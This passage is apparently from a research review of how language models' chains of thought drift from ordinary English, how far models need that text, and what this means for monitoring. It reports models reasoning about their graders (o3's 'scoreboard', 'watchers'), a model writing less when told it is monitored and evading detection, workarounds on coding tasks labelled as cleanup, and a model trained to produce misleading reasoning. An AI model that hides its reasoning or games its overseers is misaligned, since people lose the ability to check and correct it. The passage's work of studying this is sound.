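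Models mainly copy writing, much of it finished work, rather than the talk that children mainly copy. A published solution usually leaves out the wrong turns and explains each step to an absent reader. A model's chain of thought therefore starts out more explicit than a child's private speech and would have to change more before an outsider couldn't follow it, which should slow the loss of legibility.

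However, finished writing rarely shows someone struggling with a hard problem for hours and leaving every dead end on the page. Where a model has few such examples to imitate, outcome rewards can have more influence on what it writes. V3.2's clipped notes and typing error suggest that its training text included some unfinished work, but DeepSeek hasn't published that text, so outsiders can't tell how much.

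A child also keeps talking with other people while her inner speech develops, whereas a model in reinforcement learning can solve millions of mathematics problems for a reward without holding a conversation. Adele Lopez, in a comment on 1a3orn's typology, suggests that embarrassment discourages people from babbling nonsense aloud, though they can still hide their incoherence in private thought. If so, conversation limits drift in inner speech only indirectly, because the two use the same words.

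Developers can provide some of this restraint through training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes a final round of reinforcement learning in which R1 also handled general requests and learned reward models scored its responses. Nobody knows to what extent this kind of training keeps the reasoning itself in ordinary language. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same problems, train one of them on conversation throughout as well, and compare how their chains of thought change.

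### Style passes from model to model

When a model learns to reason from another model's output, its reasoning is further removed from human text, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. Marjanović and colleagues recount that DeepSeek first collected reasoning from several sources, including R1-Zero chains that people had filtered and corrected. It fine-tuned a model on this collection and trained it further with reinforcement learning. That model then generated about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek filtered these, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and used the whole set to retrain the original base model. Most of the reasoning that R1 was trained to imitate therefore came from a model, although people had influenced it at several points.

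Training a model on another model's output is called distillation, and it can transfer style thoroughly. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model to predict the products of chemical reactions by training it on 40,000 chains of thought written by Kimi K3. They counted how many chains contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider".

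| Source of the chains | Share with a phrase of reconsideration |
|---|---|
| Qwen model before training | 100% |
| Teacher's chains | 11% |
| Qwen model after copying them | 13% |
| Same model after two rounds of training on its own output | 15% |

Copying the teacher almost erased the student model's old habit, and training on its own answers hardly brought it back. The teacher may have written so directly because it could see the correct product, or because the researchers had asked for concise chains in a fixed format. Either way, the student learned the style even though neither condition applied to it. When Aneesh and colleagues prompted the student to consider alternatives, it used about 2.4 times as many phrases of reconsideration per token but was no more accurate.

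Phrase counts capture only the surface of a style, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) introduces a way to trace single sentences by comparing the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the distilled student assign to each one. If the distilled student writes a sentence that the teacher finds much more probable than the original student does, the sentence probably came from the teacher. Researchers could use the same comparison to trace an odd word from one generation of models to the next.

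Training a model on another model's reasoning can pass on strange habits as well as readable ones. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models on reasoning from o3, which would explain why some of the same odd words appear in both. Another commenter thinks that Claude models may be readable partly because they were trained on reasoning from earlier Claude models. Both are guesses about private training data. If they are right, strange reasoning in several related models may be evidence of only one episode of drift.

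A model's chain of thought can become training text for the next model, including any private meanings its words have acquired, so drift can build up over generations. People have no close equivalent. Children hear what their parents say aloud but not their inner speech, so the parents' private meanings are mostly not passed on.

Each transfer also gives developers a chance to remove strange text before the next model copies it, as DeepSeek did when it filtered R1's examples. Repeated nonsense is easy to spot, but one commenter pointed out that if nearly every o3 transcript contains some odd words, filtering can't produce a perfectly clean set. Semantic drift is even harder to remove, because a sentence that uses "notebook" for a running total looks like ordinary English.

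## Whether models use and need the text

A model that learned its wording from people will write text that looks like human reasoning, whether or not it reasons with that text. It uses the text if changing the words would change the answer, and it needs the text if it couldn't reach the answer without it. Current models generally use and need the text on hard problems, but often do neither on easy ones. More problems are becoming easy for them.

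### The sceptics' case

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling a chain of thought "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that writing it improves models' performance, and they do not object to research into how it helps. But they deny that a person can read it as a series of logical steps from the question to the answer. In their view, a chain's resemblance to human scratch work, with its "hmm" and "wait a minute", is little evidence that these words do the same job for a model as for a person.

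Kambhampati and colleagues give DeepSeek's "aha moment" as an example. A person who says "aha" has usually just had a sudden change of mind. They argue that a model has no such inner state, because the only difference in its computation after the "aha" is that the input is one token longer. That is the only difference in the input, but the activations the network computes from it can still change sharply from one token to the next, and researchers can measure whether they do.

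The sceptics also think the comparison with human thought has misled developers. DeepSeek gave R1 extra training partly to stop it mixing English and Chinese, and other researchers have treated longer chains as a sign of harder thinking. If the meaning of the text doesn't affect the model's answer, neither practice has much to do with getting that answer right.

### Traces from the wrong maze

A long chain of thought in English is too ambiguous for anyone to check rigorously, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the model had to write a path from a start cell to a goal. Before the path, it wrote a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next from the cell with the lowest score

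$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n).$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of rows plus columns between $n$ and the goal. A cell five steps from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. Because these rules are exact, a program can check every line of the record, or trace.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from correct traces. For others, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with another maze's search record, followed by its own correct path. They also trained a model on paths alone. The table shows how often each model wrote a correct path.

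| Training mazes and test mazes | Paths alone | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops; same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops; caves carved by a random walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls; same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls; caves carved by a random walk | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, but on loop-free mazes they did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and on the other mazes they did far better. Models trained on correct traces also sometimes found the goal after writing an invalid trace.

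Further training with GRPO could weaken the link between valid traces and correct answers. One model had learned from correct traces on mazes with randomly placed walls. GRPO raised its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered its share of valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the equivalent model for loop-free mazes, that share stayed at 97–98%, so GRPO doesn't always make traces less valid.

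These validity figures are strict because a single illegal step makes a whole trace invalid, even if the rest of it was useful. The results with shuffled traces are harder to dismiss, because a trace from a different maze can't supply intermediate results for this one. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens help the model fit itself to the solutions. A trace may also give the network more positions at which to compute.

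The experiment has limited implications for other problems because the answer to a maze is a path of many moves, and the model reads back each move before it writes the next. The answer itself therefore provides some working memory even when the trace is useless, whereas an answer that is a single number provides none.

Valmeekam and colleagues also shuffled only part of a smaller set of 50,000 traces. As the shuffled share grew, accuracy fell at first and then recovered, until models trained on the fully shuffled set did at least as well as those trained on the correct one. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. But the dip also suggests that models trained on correct traces do rely on the contents, since a few wrong traces would otherwise have done little harm. The researchers got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen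 model that had already learned from ordinary text.

If text can help a model without meaning what it says, the model can use it as working memory without its meaning being preserved. Outcome rewards preserve an intermediate result only when losing it leads to wrong answers. In the shuffled mazes, the text described the wrong maze throughout, but the path was still usually right, so an outcome reward would seldom penalize the mismatch.

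Outcome rewards had a milder effect of this kind on a model that works with images. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw a box around the object that would serve a stated purpose, such as holding soapy water. Apart from a check on formatting, the reward depended only on how well the box fitted. Of the boxes that this training corrected, 15.8% came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training. The reasoning and the box still agreed in the large majority of cases.

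### Answers that come before the reasoning

Some chains of thought make sense as reasoning but come too late to affect the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for these in R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by stopping each chain at many points and trying to predict the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input), made the model answer immediately, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far indicated an answer. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet indicate.

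In 215 of 522 R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer from beginning to end. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted R1's final answer at once, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

By contrast, all three methods started near chance on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and improved together as the text grew. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the outside reader gained accuracy. For R1, it was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions also lagged behind its answers.

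A model can also write out correct arithmetic that it doesn't need to reach its answer. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a model had to say which of five students ran fastest. A reading of its activations at the first step gave the final answer a probability of 0.97. The model then took ten more steps, all correct, to work out the average speeds before naming Evelyn. The paper cautions that its method may detect commitment to a particular answer token rather than knowledge of the solution. A lucky early guess could produce the same reading.

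The probe also allows a test of the sceptics' argument about "aha". Boppana and colleagues counted the steps at which the models backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In the R1 responses where the probe was confident throughout, there were 0.020 such steps per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. These words therefore carry some information about the model's internal state, contrary to what Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, but they don't reliably mark the moment it changes. On the factual questions, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS's tended to precede them, and the pattern depended on how the researchers defined a shift. A model might also write "wait" more often on questions that look difficult, whether or not its internal state has just changed.

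Much of the later text can be cut with little loss of accuracy. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the factual questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The probe's confidence on the science questions grew along with the text, so this result doesn't show that the model could have skipped the first half as well.

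### Computation that leaves no words

In the cases so far, the model wrote at least something relevant to the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) replaced the reasoning with filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it held no information about any of them. Each model saw ten solved examples in this format and then had to answer a new question straight after the filler.

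With this filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on sums of five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Earlier models had gained nothing from writing dots. The effect still varies by model and type of filler. GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task. Qwen3-235B benefited from listing animals on one task, but counting didn't help it on either of these two.

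Filler can't increase serial depth, but it can give the network more places to do side calculations in parallel. This doesn't explain every gain, because on one version of the multiplication task, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question. Part of the benefit may come from changes in position or attention.

Repeating irrelevant words aloud hurt people's performance in Emerson and Miyake's experiments because it blocked useful inner speech. Filler doesn't do this to a model that isn't allowed to write out its reasoning, because there is no written reasoning for it to displace.

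Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help with a task that leaves no trace in the text. They instructed Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its multiplication was no less accurate. This check is very simple, since a product is odd only when both numbers end in an odd digit. Filler didn't significantly help with harder conditions, such as one based on the remainder after dividing by three.

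Training didn't easily move reasoning out of the visible text. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain fillers but no lasting advantage from using them. In another experiment, the model had to write reasoning about two questions, and the reward encouraged it to hide its work on the second inside its reasoning about the first. It never learned to do this and instead found loopholes in the reward. Under one version of the reward, deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered accuracy on the second question to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored accuracy to 96.5%, so the model was relying on some text being there, regardless of its content.

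A different reward did change how the model used ordinary words. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers, but subtracted the probability that an untrained copy would answer correctly after reading the same reasoning. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", continue with spurious reasoning to a wrong conclusion, and then give the early answer as its final one. "Wait" normally signals a correction, but here it introduced the spurious reasoning. This is semantic drift in plain English, but it arose from a reward for misleading a reader, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary outcome rewards would do.

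### What happens without the text

On harder problems, models are much less accurate when they can't write out their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares two open models with reasoning switched on and off. Switching it off lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 70.0% to 30.5% and GLM-5.2's from 89.9% to 21.4%. When the researchers got the models to write their reasoning in the content of tool calls instead, accuracy recovered to 73.3% and 84.3%. Apparently the models need to write their reasoning somewhere, but it matters little where. A developer who wants to know what a model can do without a chain of thought therefore has to check that it isn't reasoning in some other part of its output.

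The content of the text matters as well. Filler helped much less than written reasoning did on the same problems. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with pairs of questions, deleting the reasoning about the second question lowered accuracy on that question, but deleting the reasoning about the first did not. Even passages that look like nonsense may contribute. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that a model was less accurate when it had to answer from the legible parts alone.

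Testing a model with its reasoning switched off probably exaggerates how much it needs that reasoning. A model that has spent months learning to write before it answers has had little practice at answering directly, as someone who always uses a calculator may be worse at mental arithmetic than they could be. Training can provide that practice. Baherwani and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which Deng and colleagues removed the steps of a chain of thought a few at a time during fine-tuning. Afterward, their model solved more than half the word problems in GSM8K with no visible reasoning.

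These results are compatible with the sceptics'. A model needs the meaning of its text when a later step depends on an earlier result that it can't compute in a single pass, but not when its layers can solve the problem unaided or when it can do the working as it writes the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues have shown that text can be useful without being meaningful, but their maze experiments don't show that meaningless text would be enough for a long proof or a difficult engineering task.

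### Why the need is shrinking

The boundary between these two groups of problems depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the same factual questions to R1 and to smaller models derived from it. In R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the probe could read the answer almost immediately. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, so the small model needed reasoning that was largely unnecessary in the large one.

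Newer models can also do more before they write anything. Without reasoning or filler, GPT-5.2 got 23.2% of Baherwani and colleagues' nested sums right, and GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's most capable model, got 99.8%. The researchers warn against using their figures to rank models, since they couldn't control how each company ran its models, but a jump this large is still hard to dismiss.

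Better text prediction seems to be one cause of better reasoning without a chain of thought (no-CoT reasoning). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that no-CoT reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity (its uncertainty in predicting text) falls. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this relationship and asks all leading developers to publish it for their own models. Draganover also proposes measuring no-CoT reasoning by a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. Task length here means the time a skilled person would take.

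Pretraining probably makes a model less dependent on writing out its reasoning, because people often write down results without the working. When a list of prices is followed by "the bill came to", the model has to add the prices within its layers to predict the next number, and it gets better at such sums as its predictions improve. Pretraining also teaches the model the human wording it uses in its chain of thought.

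Pachocki and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor could catch misbehaviour, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. This conclusion is more credible because OpenAI has a commercial interest in smarter models and no obvious interest in announcing this drawback.

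The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, has reached a similar view from outside the companies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This finding covers monitoring as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from reasoning without text. Monitors typically read an agent's actions as well as its reasoning (AI Security Institute blog, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so losing the text would remove one of their two main sources.

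### Looped models

A change of design can reduce the need for text more abruptly than better prediction does. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped model sends the output of the last layer back to the first and runs the same layers again. If $F$ stands for a stack of 50 layers and $h^{(0)}$ for the activations at the start, four passes give

$$h^{(k+1)} = F\big(h^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3.$$

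A model that runs 50 layers four times has the same serial depth as an ordinary model with 200 separate layers, but it stores only a quarter as many layers.

The loop carries results from later layers back to earlier ones, which is one of the things writing does in an ordinary model. It carries far more at a time than a written token can, because it returns the complete activations, which nobody can read as text.

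Suppose a model playing the shell game can follow one swap per layer. On a list of 1,000 swaps, an ordinary 50-layer model would have to write down the ball's position 20 times, including the final answer. If the model ran through its layers four times per token, it would have to write the position only five times, and a reader checking the work would have to follow 200 swaps between one note and the next. Looping therefore raises the number of swaps the model can follow without writing, but would remove the limit only if the model could keep looping for as long as the problem required.

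Leading developers may already be using this design. draganover cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Safety researchers say the model does less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to disclose such changes. Outside reports can't distinguish the effect of looping from that of a larger or better-trained model, but Pachocki and colleagues say that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

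### Words as one aid among several

As language models get better at solving problems without chain-of-thought, they become more like people, for whom words are one of several aids to thought. Writing out text used to be a model's only way to extend a long calculation, but fewer problems now require it.

Human inner speech is no safer a guide to drift when models, like people, can often manage without the text. The need for memory was one of the few things that stopped outcome rewards from removing a chain of thought's content or its connection to the problem. Once a model can solve a problem without the text, it can get the right answer even if steps are wrong or missing. A length penalty can then quickly remove the unneeded steps. Without a penalty, they may persist as habit, and their meaning can change. People also have to use the words of their inner speech in conversation, which helps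 keep the meanings stable.

A model's no longer needing the text doesn't by itself push the wording in any particular direction. New usages are still more likely to arise on problems the model solves only some of the time, but they could then spread to its reasoning about easier problems, where a changed meaning doesn't lower its score. When a task has too many dependent steps for even a looped model to handle internally, the text still serves as working memory and has to keep its essential content, though perhaps as sparser notes.

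Text that the model doesn't need should also be easier to bring back to ordinary English, since a developer can retrain the wording without making the model worse at the task. But the restored text might reveal very little, because a model that already has its answer can write a clear or strange explanation without describing how it got there.

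## How far chains of thought have drifted

Models from several developers have written chains of thought that people struggle to read, but researchers disagree about why. Some think outcome rewards push wording away from ordinary language by default, unless a developer acts to keep it readable. Others think the strangest text comes from quirks in the training of a few models. The clearest evidence of drift comes from one company, OpenAI. A widely cited study of other companies' models was undermined by a faulty setup.

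### Six possible causes

1a3orn proposes six causes of strange text, which can act together, and suggests evidence that would point to each.

| Cause | What the strange text does | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | Lets the model think more efficiently than English does | Removing the words badly hurts accuracy, and their frequencies follow the same law as words in human languages |
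| Spandrels | Nothing | Removing the words costs little or nothing |
| Context refresh | Breaks the model out of a rut | The text comes in long blocks, removing it hurts somewhat, and models with tools write less of it |
| Obfuscation | Hides the reasoning from readers | The text is more common when someone is likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Nothing, because the wording changes at random | Penalising the text costs no accuracy |
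| Conflicting habits | Nothing, because two learned routines interfere with each other | The text appears on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two subjects, and doesn't increase much during training |

Context refresh is the idea, suggested by 1a3orn, that a stretch of filler pushes the old line of reasoning further back in the text, which makes it easier for the model to try something else. A model that is stuck on a problem can't go for a walk as a person might, so it can only keep writing. In one o3 transcript that fits this idea well, the model repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the question. A single transcript can't show that the repetition helped. Researchers could test this by interrupting such loops early in many attempts and checking whether the model then solved fewer problems.

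Deleting the odd words is a simple way to test whether a model thinks with them, but a drop in accuracy could have other causes. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology, Arun Jose, who has studied illegible reasoning in several models, notes that a model that normally writes these words may do worse without them only because the edited text is unfamiliar. Jose also suggests that the words might help regardless of their meaning, because writing them gives the network extra passes in which to compute. Replacing them with the same number of neutral words would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy held up, the model was probably using the extra passes rather than the words' meaning.

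A record of training could separate spandrels from natural drift, because a spandrel should be more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, while a word that drifts in at random should not. Deleting the words or adding a penalty can't separate the two, because the words are useless under both explanations.

The frequency test is also weak. In human languages, the frequency of the word with rank $r$ (1 for the most common word, 2 for the next, and so on) roughly follows the Zipf–Mandelbrot law,

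$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+b)^a},$$

where $C$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the text. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. But random typing comes close to this pattern too, if the space bar separates the "words". Failing the test would count against a new language, but passing it would prove very little.

1a3orn expects real cases to involve a mix of explanations. A word might begin as a spandrel, a by-product of training with no function, then later help the model get unstuck, and eventually take on a meaning. A test at the end of training could then show that the word is useful, even though it had no use when it first spread.

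### Evidence on obfuscation and natural drift

1a3orn cites word counts that are slight evidence against the idea that o3 uses strange words to hide its reasoning. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary human text, but only 6,943 times as common in its reasoning about alignment puzzles. If o3 were using such words to hide its reasoning, it should use them more on tests of its alignment, where a person is more likely to be reading.

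A model could still be hiding its reasoning if it obscured every topic equally. 1a3orn considers this unlikely because the model would have to be remarkably consistent. The counts are good evidence that "marinade" isn't a response to being watched, but they don't rule out that a model could hide its reasoning more subtly in ordinary words.

The evidence on natural drift comes from DeepSeek. After R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a second reward to R1's training, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language:

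$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain}}.$$

The mixed version of the shopping example, "3 notebooks cost 12, 笔 cost 4, 一共 16", would score 0.6 with English as the target, because three of its five words are English. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance. 1a3orn concludes that natural drift can't be the whole explanation, since preventing a useless change shouldn't lower performance. Sullivan and Koller think the drop fits their theorem that limiting drift limits reward.

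The small drop in performance doesn't show that mixing languages helped R1 reason, though. Any second reward competes with the first, and the language-consistency reward also discourages habits the model could have learned from bilingual people. It wouldn't detect semantic drift either, since "The notebook is 16", with "notebook" meaning the running total, would receive the full reward.

### Mixed languages and gibberish

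R1-Zero, which was trained without supervised fine-tuning, is the closest thing to a test of outcome rewards alone. Its chains of thought mixed languages and were hard to read. This supports the claim that outcome rewards allow wording to change, but it doesn't show that any words changed their meaning.

Language mixing has since appeared in a much newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's safety tests, includes figures from Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version.

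| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share fell slightly before rising about 46-fold, so the trend wasn't steady. Apollo found that the foreign words often fitted the sentence but were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, a pattern that sensible word choice doesn't explain.

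Counting foreign characters misses other kinds of drift. GPT-5 used very few, but Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of its reasoning that the evaluation group METR found while testing the model. The passage includes the line "Ear illusions." between scraps of punctuation. A developer who tracked only non-Latin script would have rated GPT-5 far more readable than GPT-5.3-Codex.

Meta reported that gibberish returned late in the training of CWM, which comes from a separate family of models. Meta wrote that this was most likely when the model was learning to carry out software engineering tasks over many steps. The passage quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's typology gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much gibberish there was.

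### Words that changed meaning in o3

The best evidence of semantic drift comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). The paper studies "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, beyond what the task itself describes. It examines copies of o3 saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

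Researchers tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across five alignment tests and checked whether each use referred to something inside the scenario or to grading or oversight outside it. The model rarely used these words early in the stage of training they studied. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario. A reader who takes "scoreboard" literally could therefore miss that the model may be referring to its own grader.

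The model also used "Redwood", apparently from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to refer to various things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. It wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests.

Part of this change may be that the model was writing about different things, rather than that its words changed meaning. Over the same stage of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that writes more often about graders needs words for them, and "watchers" is a natural choice, though "scoreboard" and "aggregator" are less obvious. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one of the tests metagaming became more common while the chains stayed about the same length.

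Some of o3's strangest words also appeared in this stage, but in places where they could have meant something. In one test, while deciding whether to break a rule against using code, the model wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can guess that this means someone may see the conversation, but not what "vantage" adds. The extreme repetition in later transcripts seems to have come mainly from fine-tuning after this stage.

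Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot the changed words, whereas a word such as "illusions" stands out at once. They also report cases where they couldn't tell from o3's reasoning why it had misbehaved. The reasoning was not legible enough to explain the behavior, even though most of the text was still English.

1a3orn's imagined islanders had four centuries for their language to change, while o3's use of words shifted within part of a single training run. The comparison is loose because nobody has measured both changes on the same scale, and small groups of people can invent slang within weeks. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning can give established words new uses during one model's development, whereas major changes in a human language usually take generations.

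### Jose's study and a faulty server

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed to show that the problem went well beyond OpenAI. It covered 14 models and found that reasoning was less legible on harder questions and in larger models trained the same way. Cutting the reasoning off once it became too illegible lowered accuracy by 53%. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that text that looks like nonsense to people can still be useful to a model.

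The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 heavily and rarely seen text like the examples in the study. Nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting the model for Jose had configured it incorrectly. One of the chains included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which looked to nostalgebraist like the random text that a badly configured server produces.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host. R1 answered each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility.

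| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new chains scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. On the questions with the least legible chains in the original data, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. Some of that fall may be luck, since nostalgebraist picked questions that had gone badly the first time. This selection doesn't affect the overall averages, which make it very likely that the original server was at fault.

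Jose found the new results convincing and accepted that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. The study's contrast between R1 and the more legible Claude models may therefore partly reflect how a company set up its server rather than how DeepSeek trained R1. Jose thinks the results for Qwen models are probably less affected, but isn't confident.

The finding about usefulness is weaker too. Cutting off the reasoning removes everything after that point, including any readable steps, so the 53% loss doesn't measure the value of the strange passages alone. Jose argues that illegible text could help a model even if plainer text would help it more. In a separate test of 100 questions, each answered 100 times, Jose found very little overall connection between legibility and accuracy. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that strange language gives models a general advantage.

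### Newer models

The latest reports describe a different problem from o3's. The main complaint in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is that the model writes too little. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, Astra's chains are shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence that a monitor needs.

OpenAI measured this by having a second model read the chains and judge whether the first had done something in particular, such as exploiting a loophole. The score is

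$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nobody.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths, but the gap narrowed when both models wrote long chains, which suggests that much of the problem was missing text. Wording also mattered in a test with impossible programming tasks. Astra tended to describe its workarounds as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described its own as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

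In one test, Astra wrote much less when told that a monitor would read its reasoning, and it sometimes escaped detection as a result. This is closer to obfuscation than anything in o3's word counts. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the immediate risk is greatest for misbehaviour that the model can plan without writing much.

Anthropic describes the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models, with more jargon. Claude models also have an idiosyncratic style in their answers, so having people read a model's answers evidently doesn't guarantee plain language. Users have built tools to translate this "Claudish" into plain English. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge.

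These newer changes look more like condensed inner speech than o3's "marinade" passages do. Experts also write in jargon and leave out steps they find obvious. But familiar drift can harm monitoring as much as alien drift, because a reader can't recover a reason the model never wrote down.

### When training makes reasoning easier to monitor

Outcome rewards can also make a chain of thought more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, rewarding only correct answers and formatting. To measure monitorability, they mainly added hints to questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. They used the same g-mean² score as OpenAI.

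Monitorability usually rose early in training, then levelled off or fell slightly. The table shows the average gains for the two models on tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
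| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each is the run's best score in the first 300 steps and so includes lucky fluctuations, but the differences between subjects are still informative. Varied training data and tasks that required following instructions helped most, while training on mathematics alone eventually reversed some of the gain. When the researchers added another 600 steps of instruction following to models trained on the other three subjects, Qwen3-4B's best score rose from 0.542 to 0.639 and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.566.

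Monitorability didn't reliably improve with performance. Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model that attends more closely to the question may mention a hint more often, even if its answer depends no more on the rest of the chain than before.

The study is good evidence against the idea that outcome rewards always make reasoning less informative from the start. It is much weaker evidence about drift over long training. Its main runs lasted 800 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and very hard problems produced almost no gain. It also didn't measure wording, so a chain could score well by mentioning the hint while using other words in new ways.

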